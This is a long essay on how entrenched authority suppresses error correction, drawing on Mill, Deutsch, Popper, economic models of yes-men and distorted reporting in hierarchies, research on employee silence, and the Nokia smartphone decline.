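# How Entrenched Authority Suppresses Truth-Seeking and Error Correction in Organisations and States

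## What error correction is and how authority can block it

Error correction means noticing a mistaken belief or policy, reporting it, believing the report and changing course. Authority that is hard to remove can block this process. Subordinates may hide a failure from their superiors, or the superiors may hear of it and not believe it. Sometimes everyone knows about the failure but nobody can make the person in charge act. Philosophers wrote about the problem long before political scientists, economists and organisational researchers began to model and measure it. It has lately entered the debate about AI, which could give powerful people better information or more flattery, and could let them govern without many of the people whose cooperation they now need.

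### The four steps

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a retail chain is replacing the software that tracks stock in ninety shops. She proposed the project, picked the supplier and promised the board that every shop would have the new system by September. In March, a tester runs a day of real sales through it and finds that it loses about one order in fifty. Four things have to happen before the company fixes the fault.

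Somebody has to notice the fault. The tester noticed it only because the schedule still included a trial. If the manager had cut the trial to save three weeks, nobody would have seen the lost orders until customers complained.

Somebody then has to report the error, with the details intact, to a person who can act on it. The tester writes "one order in fifty", but his boss, who prepares the monthly summary, may turn that into "minor data issues".

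If the figure reaches the manager, she still has to believe it. She may dismiss it because she decides that the tester set up the trial badly, or because she remembers that he preferred a different supplier.

Somebody also has to act on the report. The manager can believe all of it and still go ahead with the launch because a delay would embarrass her. The board can then overrule her or replace her with someone who will stop the launch. Replacing her works even if she never changes her mind, as long as the board hears the report and believes it.

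Because a correction needs all four steps, small chances of failure at each step add up. If each step goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the company corrects only about two faults in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If only one report in ten gets through, nine faults in ten go uncorrected, even with perfect testers and a perfectly open-minded manager. In practice, the steps affect one another. A tester who expects disbelief may not bother to report, and testers whose reports go nowhere soon stop looking hard. An outsider who hears no complaints therefore cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or people have given up.

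*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions learn about the AI they depend on, divides the failures in a similar way: nobody records the relevant experience, the records and speakers cannot reach decision-makers, or the evidence reaches people who lack the authority to act. Its conditions for success are protection for speakers, available evidence and an authorised body that has to respond. Disbelief should be listed as a separate failure, because a protected speaker can reach the right body and still fail to convince it.

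### Authority, power and entrenchment

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out their will despite resistance. He used a separate term, usually translated as "imperative control", for the probability that people will obey a command. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on who decides in organisations that use AI agents, draws on Weber to argue that a formal right to give an order does not guarantee obedience.

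Authority involves acceptance as well as power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative authority, roughly a right to rule, from de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them, or enough of its officials, think it has that right. Whether errors get corrected depends mostly on de facto authority. The tester keeps quiet because the manager can decide his future, whether or not she has a right to.

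Power can also work without anyone giving a command. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets out the standard accounts. Robert Dahl measured one person's power over another by how far the first can get the second to act differently from how he would have acted if left alone, as when the manager gets the tester to sign off a system the tester distrusts. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control of the agenda, which is the power to keep options from being discussed. If the monthly meeting covers only the launch date, cancelling the launch never comes up. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which leaves them with no grievance to report. A team that has come to want the September launch as much as the manager does may regard the lost orders as a minor detail.

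An entrenched authority is a person or group whose power to decide is hard for others to remove, whatever their record. Entrenchment is different from strength. A British prime minister has sweeping powers but can lose office within days of losing Parliament's support, while a founder who holds most of a company's voting shares may be impossible to remove even if the company is tiny. Entrenchment can also be useful, and many countries make judges hard to dismiss so that governments cannot punish them for their rulings.

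Authority can come from position or from knowledge. According to the theologian Schubert Ogden, a person has authority by knowledge in some domain if others believe what she says there because she says it, and authority by office if others do what she commands because she commands it. On the question of lost orders, the tester has the knowledge and the manager has the office. That division is fine as long as his knowledge informs her commands. It becomes a problem when people treat her office as evidence and believe the software is sound because the person in charge is sure of it.

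### Mill on silencing and infallibility

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument against letting authority settle what is true. People who want to suppress an opinion deny that it is true, but they could be mistaken. If they stop others from hearing it, they decide the question for everyone, and only someone who could not be wrong would be entitled to do that. Mill did not object to people feeling certain of their opinions. In his view, they assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side.

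Mill then considered the objection that governments should be free to ban doctrines they think false and dangerous, since they already act on fallible judgement in other matters. They have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. He replied that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. Unlike a bad tax, a ban on criticism takes away the means of discovering that it was a mistake. By the same reasoning, the manager may go ahead with the launch on her best judgement, but if she forbids further trials, she loses her grounds for thinking that judgement good.

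Mill argued that a belief's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion, and that judging it needs open discussion as much as judging its truth does. He was answering those defenders of censorship who say that a belief deserves protection because it is useful, whether or not it is true. The manager, for example, might say that the team's morale depends on the September date.

This rests on a theory of how people get things right. Mill thought most people were poor judges of anything not self-evident, and that eminent people of the past were not much better. But he held that human errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through experience and discussion together. Experience alone is not enough, because few facts are clear without interpretation. If one order in fifty is lost, the cause could be bad software, a faulty network in one shop or a badly designed trial, and people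 find out which by arguing about it. Mill also wrote that absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel complete confidence in their opinions on nearly every subject.

Mill's argument applies to social pressure as well as legal censorship. He held that social disapproval is as effective as legal punishment against people who depend on others' goodwill for a living. That group includes most employees. The argument shows that silencing critics destroys the grounds for confidence in an opinion, but it doesn't establish how often free discussion arrives at the truth. Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always beats persecution, and counted at least twenty reformations that authorities put down before Luther's. The only advantage he claimed for truth was that someone will generally rediscover it, perhaps centuries later.

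### Deutsch on power and learning

Mill explained why people need correction, and the political scientist Karl Deutsch (1912–1992) explained why the powerful can go without it for so long. Deutsch thought of governments in terms of cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback, which his friend Norbert Wiener founded. He argued that a political system survives only if it can learn. *Practising Politics with Alert Senses* (Senghaas, 2012), a memorial essay on Deutsch, quotes his definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn".

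Whether people are forced to notice a mistake depends on who bears the loss. A market trader who misjudges what customers want has unsold fruit by evening and buys differently the next day. A retail manager can order ninety shops to count their missing stock by hand for months and call the new system a success. Her error is expensive, but nothing forces her to notice it because the loss falls on others.

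Senghaas interprets Deutsch's definition as saying that power belongs to those who believe they do not need to learn. Deutsch's own claim is slightly different, because it concerns whether people can avoid learning without being harmed. A secure ruler may still be curious and listen well, though the definition implies only that nobody will make her. People can also keep believing they do not need to learn after this has stopped being true. A government that has ignored its generals for a decade without harm may still ignore them in the year it loses a war.

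Learning can fail for reasons other than power, as Deutsch's list of symptoms of "pathological" learning shows. Senghaas gives them as a loss of the resources needed to steer, a narrowing flow of information from outside, a failure of the internal checks by which a system monitors itself, a loss of memory, and a loss of the capacity to reorganise, first in part and then fundamentally. Narrowed information and failed checks stop people from noticing and reporting faults. Without the capacity to reorganise, a government can be too weak to change anything even when everyone in it knows and believes the bad news.

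Deutsch also thought that large organisations can be stupider than the people in them. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, quotes his remark that Hobbes's Leviathan, the state imagined as a giant made up of its subjects, may be "more slow-witted than his components", even though it sees further than they do. The retail chain is in this position from the day of the trial, because its tester knows something that the company effectively does not. Taylor and Russett (2020), in *Karl W. Deutsch*, record that he described the Soviet Union more harshly, as "all mouth and no ear".

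### Popper's removal test

If a ruler can get by without learning, other people need some way to act without her. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the test of a political system. Four decades after publishing *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he thought readers had still not properly understood its most important point, and he restated it in *On the Theory of Democracy* (*Der Spiegel*, 1987). He argued that there are only two forms of state: those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed, and those in which they cannot. He rejected the old question of whether the people, the best or the workers should rule, because it matters little who rules if others can dismiss them peacefully. A government has a strong incentive to keep people content if voters can throw it out, but loses that incentive when it knows they cannot easily do so.

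Popper did not think that holding elections was enough. He criticised proportional representation because a governing party can lose its majority but remain the largest party and stay in power with the help of a small partner. He preferred two large parties because he thought a disastrous defeat usually forces the loser to change. It is debatable whether two-party systems do learn faster, but he was right that a formal procedure for removing those in power may seldom remove anyone.

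The test mainly concerns action and barely covers the earlier steps. Voters can dismiss a government only for faults they have heard of, and a government that wants to keep people content has an incentive to hide bad news until after the election. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes Popper as writing that democratic institutions are not "faultless or foolproof" and do not ensure wise policies.

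Bloodshed is also too coarse a measure for most organisations, because dismissing a manager doesn't require violence. In a newsletter essay on Popper, Samuel Kuypers extends the test from violence to how hard it is to replace a ruler. One can then measure degrees of entrenchment by asking how many people must agree to a removal, how long it takes, and what happens to those who try and fail.

### What counts as suppression

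Many errors survive for reasons unrelated to authority. Authority suppresses a correction when someone's power, or other people's fear of it, blocks one of the four steps, and that step would have happened if the person had lacked the power. This test is counterfactual, like Dahl's definition of power, and the answer is not always clear.

Honest error can occur without anyone concealing facts. *Opinion and Power*, an essay using French examples, blames the great French economic mistakes between the two world wars on inadequate knowledge of facts and basic data, rather than on false doctrine or the party in office. The harder case is that of people who could have known the facts but preferred not to. English law has recognised this since *Regina v Sleep* in 1861, the case to which The Cynefin Co's *Wilful blindness* traces the idea of a person who wilfully "shut his eyes to the fact". A manager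 who cancels a trial because she suspects what it will find is doing the same. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser notes that deliberate ignorance in a group becomes a question of who holds the knowledge and who holds the authority to decide. In this example, the manager's choice also keeps the board ignorant.

Overload is a failure of capacity. A minister who receives a thousand pages a day will miss warnings even if everyone is frank, so the remedy is better sorting. But the choice of sorting method can still let rank determine what gets through. If the minister's office passes on only what comes from heads of department, the overload is real, but the minister will also miss the warnings that those heads would rather withhold.

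Secrecy is often legitimate, as with medical records or plans for a military operation, and it need not block correction if somebody with the power to act can still see what is secret. Harder cases arise among colleagues. *Concerted ignorance (1979)*, a study of cover-ups in organisations, describes how people at work negotiate what they will know about one another's performance. Some of this is ordinary privacy that few people would want to work without, but these arrangements can also leave a whole department unaware that one of its members is failing badly. The study recommends staff turnover and a dual organisational system to make such strategic ignorance less likely.

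Propaganda differs from suppression in that it adds messages instead of removing them. A government can spread slogans in public and still read accurate reports in private. But propaganda also suppresses the truth when the official message makes it dangerous to contradict. Suppose the manager tells the whole company in a newsletter that the project is on schedule. She hasn't forbidden the tester to report otherwise, but his report now contradicts his superior's published statement. Deutsch's account of extreme ideology, which Alker quotes, describes when propaganda starts to harm the people who produce it. In this account, an ideology is extreme to the extent that the messages it prefers override urgent and relevant messages from reality.

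### Why suppression needs no bad intent

Authorities need not be dishonest or tyrannical to block error correction. Mill deliberately chose examples of suppressors who meant well. He thought the court that condemned Socrates honestly found him guilty. His most striking case was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the gentlest of rulers and as enlightened as anyone then alive. In Mill's account, Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together and that he had a duty to protect it. His sincerity made him more willing to act on a belief that nobody was in a position to correct.

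People in authority can also protect their position without being aware of it. In *Social Science Research and National Security*, Pool, Coale and colleagues (1963) considered why the American military had welcomed social scientists for tasks such as selecting personnel but had been slower to involve them in strategy. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote the opening chapter, observed that managers always call in experts with some reservations, because a successful expert may make a subject so technical that the manager loses part of the job. The manager therefore tries, "even if unconsciously", to confine the expert to a supporting role. Pool did not mean this as an accusation, and he thought the military more receptive to science than most professions. He pointed out that university social scientists were happy to propose research on influence in marketing and public affairs, but had always dismissed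 studies of their influence on their own students as unfeasible.

A leader's good intentions may not even affect how subordinates behave. The retail manager can sincerely order her staff to tell her about every fault. In Weber's terms, her right to give the order is separate from the probability that they will obey it. They may not obey, because they know she decides their pay and some will guess at what she hopes to hear.

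## Why subordinates tell superiors what they want to hear

A subordinate with bad news can withhold it or soften it. Softening is harder to detect, because the superior receives a report and has no sign that anyone has altered it. This shading of information to please or placate superiors is called upward distortion. The extreme case is the yes-man, who reports what his superior already believes instead of what he has observed. Fear and vanity explain some of this behaviour, but the economist Canice Prendergast showed that yes-men can arise without either. A firm can produce them simply by trying to reward hard work, even if the boss wants the truth.

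### Paying for agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analysed firms that base a worker's pay on a supervisor's personal judgement of the work. Many firms have to do this because objective measures of performance are rare, as Prendergast and Topel note in *Favoritism in Organizations*. The economist Robin Hanson summarises the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number. An employee can investigate it, and his estimate becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can judge his estimate only by comparing it with hers, so she has to pay him for being close to hers.

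Suppose the tester at the retail chain has to estimate how many hours of staff time the new stock software will save each shop per month. The manager believes it is 100. The tester times the work in several shops and gets 60. His bonus is £1,000, minus £10 for every hour by which his report differs from the manager's figure.

This scheme works well if he has no idea what she thinks. Both are estimating the same quantity, so his best chance of landing near her figure is to get near the truth. Suppose his errors have variance σ_S², hers have variance σ_B², and the two are independent. The gap between an honest report and her figure then has variance σ_S² + σ_B². He can't reduce her errors, but careful work reduces his own and so raises his average bonus.

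Suppose a firm pays a subordinate £1,000, less £10 for every hour by which his estimate for a project differs from his manager's. He can easily guess her figure if she has spent months promoting the project. If he knows it is 100 hours and his honest estimate is 60, he earns £600 by reporting 60 and £1,000 by reporting 100. Cutting the penalty to £1 an hour would reduce the gain from lying to £40, and he might then prefer to tell the truth, but it would also cut the reward for careful work to a tenth. Because the same payment rewards both effort and agreement, strengthening the incentive to work carefully also strengthens the incentive to lie.

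Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. In this model the problem remains even when workers don't mind risk, although economists often explain weak incentive pay by workers' dislike of risking their income. The same reasoning may account for some office rules that look wasteful. Senior managers can check supervisors' ratings to prevent favouritism, but Prendergast and Topel point out that such checks can create yes-men, since a supervisor can satisfy them by rating people as his own boss would. They argue that firms therefore tend to make pay less sensitive to performance, attach wages to jobs and follow bureaucratic procedures, even when everyone can see that a procedure has produced a poor result.

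### What a rational boss loses

In practice, the tester probably has only a hint of what the manager thinks. Suppose a remark she made in a meeting suggests a figure of 100 hours, such hints are typically off by about 20 hours, and his measurements and her estimates also typically differ by about 20. His measurement of 60 and the hint of 100 are then equally good guides to her figure, so he reports the midpoint, 80. More generally, if the errors follow a normal distribution and he knows nothing else, his best report is wS + (1 − w)H, where S is his measurement, H is the hint, σ_H² is the variance of the hint's error, and w = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_S² + σ_B²). As the hint gets more precise, w falls from near 1 to near 0, and his report moves from close to his measurement to mostly repeating her opinion.

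A rational manager knows that he does this. If she also knew that his hint was 100, she could work out his measurement (2 × 80 − 100 = 60). But she doesn't know exactly what his hint was. A report of 80 could come from a measurement of 60 and a hint of 100, or from a measurement of 100 and a hint of 60. Her best guess is that he measured 80. That guess is right on average over all the occasions when she believes 100 and hears 80, but this time it is 20 hours too high.

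So the manager loses information without being systematically misled. The loss matters most when she wants to know whether she is wrong. If the tester reports 98, he may have reached that number independently, or he may be repeating her estimate after hearing it in the corridor. Prendergast also found that conformity is likely to make firms centralise their decisions more. A plausible reason is that a manager who learns less from her staff has more reason to rely on her own opinion.

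### Contracts that reward honesty

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the conflict between effort and honesty comes from badly designed pay. Under what they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The firm then reaches the "first best", meaning it does as well as if it could observe the worker's effort and information directly.

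Suppose the manager asks the tester both what he measured and what he thinks she expects. She promises to average the two numbers, as he would have done privately, and to pay him more the closer the average is to her own figure. If he answers 60 and 100, the average is 80 and he earns £800. He would have earned the same by reporting a single figure of 80, so he has no reason to lie. Careful measurement still raises his expected bonus, and the manager also learns that he measured 60.

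This works in a real office only if the manager knows how reliable the subordinate's measurements and hints are, because she needs to know that to choose the right weights. She can realistically know it for timings in a shop, but much less so for a judgement about whether a colleague is ready for promotion.

The manager must also be honest about her own figure, because she pays the bonus and could save money by saying afterwards that she had expected 130. MacLeod and Tan studied contracts in which both sides have private information, and found that the contract must then punish an untruthful boss as well. They also found that contracts are much more complex for experts who report first, such as physicians and financial advisers. The manager could avoid some of these problems by recording her figure with the finance department before the trial.

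A harder problem is that the tester rarely has only the bonus at stake. The manager also decides who gets promoted and who loses their job in the next round of cuts. A tester who answers "60 and 100" has told her in writing that he thinks she is wrong, and the contract doesn't stop her from holding it against him. Even a contract that covered everything would need somebody to enforce it against her. A retail manager has a board above her, but a dictator can break any promise to his advisers. Ewerhart and Schmitz are right that paying for effort need not produce yes-men, but their remedy is hardest to use where authority is most entrenched.

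### Shading without a bonus

Advisers may slant their reports even when they have no bonus to win and have the same goals as their superior. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) modelled an adviser who cares only about good decisions, now and in the future. The decision-maker cannot be sure that the adviser is unbiased, because some advisers always push in one direction.

The tester at the retail chain is in this position, because the manager remembers that he preferred a different supplier. She thinks he may be fair, or he may want the launch cancelled whatever the trial finds. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the software is faulty, and knows that his trials give the right answer 80% of the time. If she is 90% sure that he is fair, an honest warning raises her estimate of a fault to about 75%, but if she is only 50% sure, it raises her estimate to 60%. His reputation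 therefore determines how much good his future warnings can do.

Biased testers give more warnings than fair ones, so in Morris's model any warning damages a tester's reputation, even if it later proves correct. A fair tester who cares enough about being heard next time will therefore say that the software is fine. But if fair testers always say that, their reassurance means nothing. Morris proved that when an adviser cares enough about reputation, the decision-maker learns nothing. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

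Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and can help decision-makers identify them. Morris found that these benefits can outweigh the harm or be outweighed by it, depending on the circumstances.

An adviser's fear of rejection can have a similar effect. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with his superior about the merits of several projects but, unlike her, sees no value in rejecting them all. When rejection is moderately attractive to her, he recommends a project that looks good to her, even if another would be better for both of them. An engineer might propose a well-known supplier instead of a better one that is harder to explain, for fear that the manager would cancel the purchase.

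In the models, a manager still learns something from the tester's report of 80, since the tester would have reported a higher number if he had measured 90. This supports a weaker claim than the saying in Discordianism, a parody religion, that communication is possible only between equals. According to that saying, people in any hierarchy distort their reports to avoid punishment for bad news, so superiors end up with a false view of the situation. How frankly people speak depends mainly on how much they need the listener. A consultant on her last day may therefore speak frankly to a chief executive. Even colleagues of the same rank will shade what they tell each other if each needs the other's good opinion.

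### Long chains of command

In a large organisation, a report usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it. The economist Anthony Downs studied what happens to it on the way. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) defines a bureau as a large organisation whose full-time staff depend on it for their income, are promoted based on assessments of their work, and produce mostly things that are not valued in any outside market. His examples include the US State Department and the Soviet central planning agency. Officials in such bureaus are in much the same position as Prendergast's workers, since their careers depend on superiors who have no sales figures to judge them by.

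Downs proposed that officials inevitably distort what they pass upwards, and that these distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of correcting themselves. The people at the top may then get a very inaccurate picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believe and want. Local officials' inflated grain reports in China during the Great Leap Forward are the best-known case. Downs later developed the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

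Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked in the US Foreign Service for nine years, similarly argued that supervisors without a clear measure of performance promote people partly for flattery, seniority and popularity, according to an essay by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson at Econlib. In theory, each rank of an intelligence service picks out the most important information from the rank below, until the president receives two pages distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of agents. According to the libertarian Mises Wire, Tullock objected that this theory does not account for whether each official has an incentive to pass on the best summary.

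Small losses compound from layer to layer, as they do across the four steps of correction. If each of five layers passes on bad news with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. About two-thirds of warnings are lost even though no official behaves outrageously, since each passes on four out of five.

The person at the top can then infer very little from the absence of bad news. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a project is failing, and she knows that staff at the bottom always raise a warning when a project is failing, and only then. If she were one layer from the bottom and heard nothing, she could lower her estimate to about 17%. With five layers in between, she should lower it only to 40%.

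Reports also deteriorate even when nobody has a motive to change them. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

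The economist Oliver Williamson used these experiments in a 1967 model of why firms stop growing. If a fraction α of a superior's intentions survives each step between levels, αⁿ⁻¹ survives through n levels. Williamson applied this to both orders travelling down and reports travelling up. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 90% of instructions survive the first step and 95% of those survive the second, so the workers receive 85.5% of the instructions intact. Williamson built on a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were especially likely to live in "purely imaginary worlds".

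Extra layers also have benefits. According to a 2026 Econlib post, a larger bureaucracy collects more information in total but transmits it less reliably. In theory, the best size is the point where the gain from one more group of experts equals the extra loss in transmission.

### When distortions cancel out

Economists disagree about whether errors compound as messages pass along a chain of command. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the chain's length, and that good monitoring can stop an organisation from losing efficiency as it grows. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy of a message cannot be more faithful than the original, and because later steps will not restore what an earlier one garbled.

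Random errors partly cancel as a report moves up a hierarchy, but errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose that a trial finds 100 lost orders and five officials pass the number up in turn. If each misreads the number he receives by about 10 in a random direction, the final figure is typically off by about 22 but is right on average. If each instead trims the number by 10% to make it look better, the person at the top hears of 59 lost orders. Officials distort reports in the same direction because each wants to please the person above him.

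Distortions in reports can cancel out if officials want different things. Downs distinguished several types of official, among them "climbers", who want power and income for themselves, and "zealots", who are devoted to a particular policy. A zealot for the old stock system would exaggerate the faults of the new one, which might offset a climber's attempts to play them down. For the same reason, an organisation may benefit from auditors who gain by finding faults.

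Opposing biases do not reliably average out to the truth. *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (Stockfisch, 1976), a RAND study, described how rival American armed services each produced their own analyses when competing for money. The Defense Department spent $176 million on such studies in fiscal year 1974. Many of them fed unproven data into unvalidated combat models and reached widely different conclusions that looked equally objective. A superior who splits the difference between two such studies has no reason to expect the right answer, and gives both sides a reason to exaggerate more next year.

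These theories are much more developed than the measurements. The 0.8 in the example above is an assumption, and real rates surely vary with the news and the organisation. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm*, half a century after Downs, that little was known about how corporate hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upwards.

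### Discounting and bypassing

A superior who knows her staff shade their reports can try to correct for it. Morris points out that no information is lost when speakers merely choose safer words and listeners can work out what they mean. If "minor data issues" always means a serious fault, she only needs to learn the code. Correcting fails when she doesn't know how much each person has shaded, and some leaders don't discount flattery at all. Correcting is also unfair to honest subordinates. If she assumes everyone hides a fifth of their problems, she will overestimate the problems of anyone who hides none, and that person soon learns to shade as well.

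Stockfisch described two other countermeasures, both of which can backfire. Superiors may set impossible targets to make people try harder, but subordinates notice that the plan isn't feasible. Superiors may also inspect more closely and demand more detail, but subordinates then manipulate the details. He thought that giving the armed services larger budgets with firm limits, and more freedom in how to spend them, would improve information because the services would have less to gain from distorting it. He considered British and American operations research during the Second World War much better than the studies of the 1970s, despite its cruder instruments. Its users had strong reasons to want accurate answers, including their own survival in combat, and they could often test an idea in operations.

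Superiors can also go round the chain. Downs argued that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels look inefficient but are necessary, because without them leaders can't tell how much the official channel distorts. If each five-layer chain has a one-in-three chance of delivering the bad news, two separate chains have a 55% chance and three have about 70%. These figures assume that the chains fail independently. If they all run through people whose promotion depends on the same executive, they will tend to lose the same warnings. Talking directly to someone one layer from the facts would give an 80% chance, which is better than all three chains together. Tullock, according to Econlib, favoured random surprise checks on subordinates' work. The retail manager could do this by visiting one of the ninety shops unannounced and counting the orders herself.

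## Why people who see a problem stay silent

Discounting and surprise visits help a superior who has received a softened report. They help less when her staff have told her nothing, because she has no report to discount and no reason to check one shop rather than another. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Employees in such organisations keep quiet because they believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

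A tester who saw orders go missing in a trial keeps silent if he leaves them out of his report. If he calls them "minor data issues", he is shading the report. A colleague who never saw the trial has nothing to report, and a personnel officer who won't discuss the tester's sick leave is keeping a confidence. The manager hears nothing from the silent tester, the colleague or the officer, so she can't easily tell silence from ignorance or discretion.

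### How a climate of silence forms

In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their argument, Morrison and Milliken try to explain why whole workforces keep quiet, rather than why one timid employee does. They start with managers, many of whom fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Many also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are selfish and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

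These fears and beliefs affect how managers organise work. A manager who thinks her staff have little to teach her keeps decisions at the top and doesn't survey them. If a stock clerk warns that a new system will lose orders, she assumes he dislikes change or hasn't understood the system. When she wants a second opinion, she asks someone who usually agrees with her.

Employees then work out together what this behaviour means. Few of them know why management ignored a particular suggestion, so they rely on gossip and on what happened to other people. After a few suggestions go unanswered, they may conclude that management ignores all of them. Morrison and Milliken expect such conclusions to be strongest among people who resemble one another, depend on one another's work and stay for years. They also expect more silence where the top team has been together for a long time, differs from the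 workforce in age, sex or ethnicity, and is separated from it by many levels of hierarchy. The managers' beliefs can even become self-fulfilling, because employees who feel shut out become less committed.

This is a theory, and other researchers dispute its starting point. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* summarises research in which managers often avoided asking for input because they lacked the authority to act on it or faced short-term targets, rather than because it threatened them. They saw no point in raising hopes they would have to disappoint. If that is right, a retail chain will gain little by training shop managers to take criticism calmly when only head office can change the software.

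### What forty employees kept to themselves

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, for 25 to 45 minutes each, about speaking to their superiors. The employees were part-time MBA students at a large urban university. They worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average.

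Thirty-four of the 40 employees (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked and ideas for improving it (35%). Some had also kept quiet about pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies (22.5%), ethics or fairness (20%) and harassment (17.5%).

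More people stayed silent because they feared a label such as "troublemaker" (30%) or damage to a relationship they relied on (27.5%) than because they feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%). A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 20% wanted to protect someone else. One man, for example, didn't want to make his predecessor look bad just before retirement. Staying silent to protect someone doesn't fit the definition of organisational silence neatly, but it also keeps the boss from hearing about the problem.

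Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labelled difficult matters so much because coworkers stop trusting the person and leave him out of discussions. He then finds it harder to get their cooperation, and his work and then his career suffer. This can happen without a boss punishing anyone. One man in information systems had raised a concern about policies and was told to shut up. He couldn't risk losing his job, and said that the experience was "making me a 'yes man'".

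A sample of 40 can show the range of motives, but it provides little evidence of how common each one is. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of people with such an experience would probably lie anywhere between about 71% and 93%, and these interviewees were fairly young volunteers from business classes, recalling past events. The ranking of reasons is even less certain, because only three more people cited fear of labels (12) than fear of retaliation (9). The 85% is the share of people who have ever kept quiet about something important, not the share of problems that go unreported, which one would need to estimate how much bad news reaches the top.

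Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. This undermines the usual assumption that a problem will come out if many people know about it. When five people each have an even chance of speaking up, the chance that all five stay silent is only about 3% if they decide independently, but it could be as high as 50% if they all hold the same belief about the boss.

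### Safety and impact

Morrison later worked with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that they found a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. The experiment helps because a survey alone can't easily show whether feeling powerless makes people quiet or keeping quiet makes them feel powerless. According to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, powerlessness had a much smaller effect on silence among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input.

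Researchers often discuss such openness in terms of psychological safety, the sense that one can take risks with other people, such as questioning a boss or admitting a mistake. UNC Executive Development reports that speaking up and withholding concerns are only very weakly related. Hiding concerns depends mainly on whether people feel safe, while offering ideas depends mainly on whether they expect to make a difference.

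The tester might therefore send the manager a dozen suggestions about screen layout and still not mention the lost orders. From a full suggestion box, the manager can infer that people expect her to act on small things, but not whether they would dare to say that her project is failing. She can encourage ideas by explaining what she did with earlier ones, but to reduce silence she has to protect people who bring up sensitive subjects or turn out to be wrong. The two motives are probably less separate in practice, since a quarter of Milliken's interviewees gave futility as a reason for withholding a concern.

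### Fear inside Nokia

In 2007, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, and it eventually left the phone business. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines why this happened, drawing on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive pressed for touch screens at meeting after meeting. But they misjudged how fast their organisation could develop the software. Middle managers knew more about this, but they were afraid of their superiors. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle managers also feared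 one another, because anyone who exposed another unit's problems could expect the same in return.

One manager wanted to challenge an impossible deadline, felt his heart race and said nothing. A software unit that expected to be late kept quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first. Some people also distorted their reports. One manager recalled a supervisor ordering changes to the data points on a chart before presenting it to executives. A top manager said that phones came out a year or two late, but people always talked about them as a month or two away. Improvements that would have taken six months therefore seemed to mean a long delay, and the executives never started them.

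Economists' models of yes-men assume that subordinates calculate what a lie will earn them. Some people at Nokia did, since promising an early delivery was a good way to get resources. But a better bonus formula would not have helped one manager much, because he said he already knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later. He compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist.

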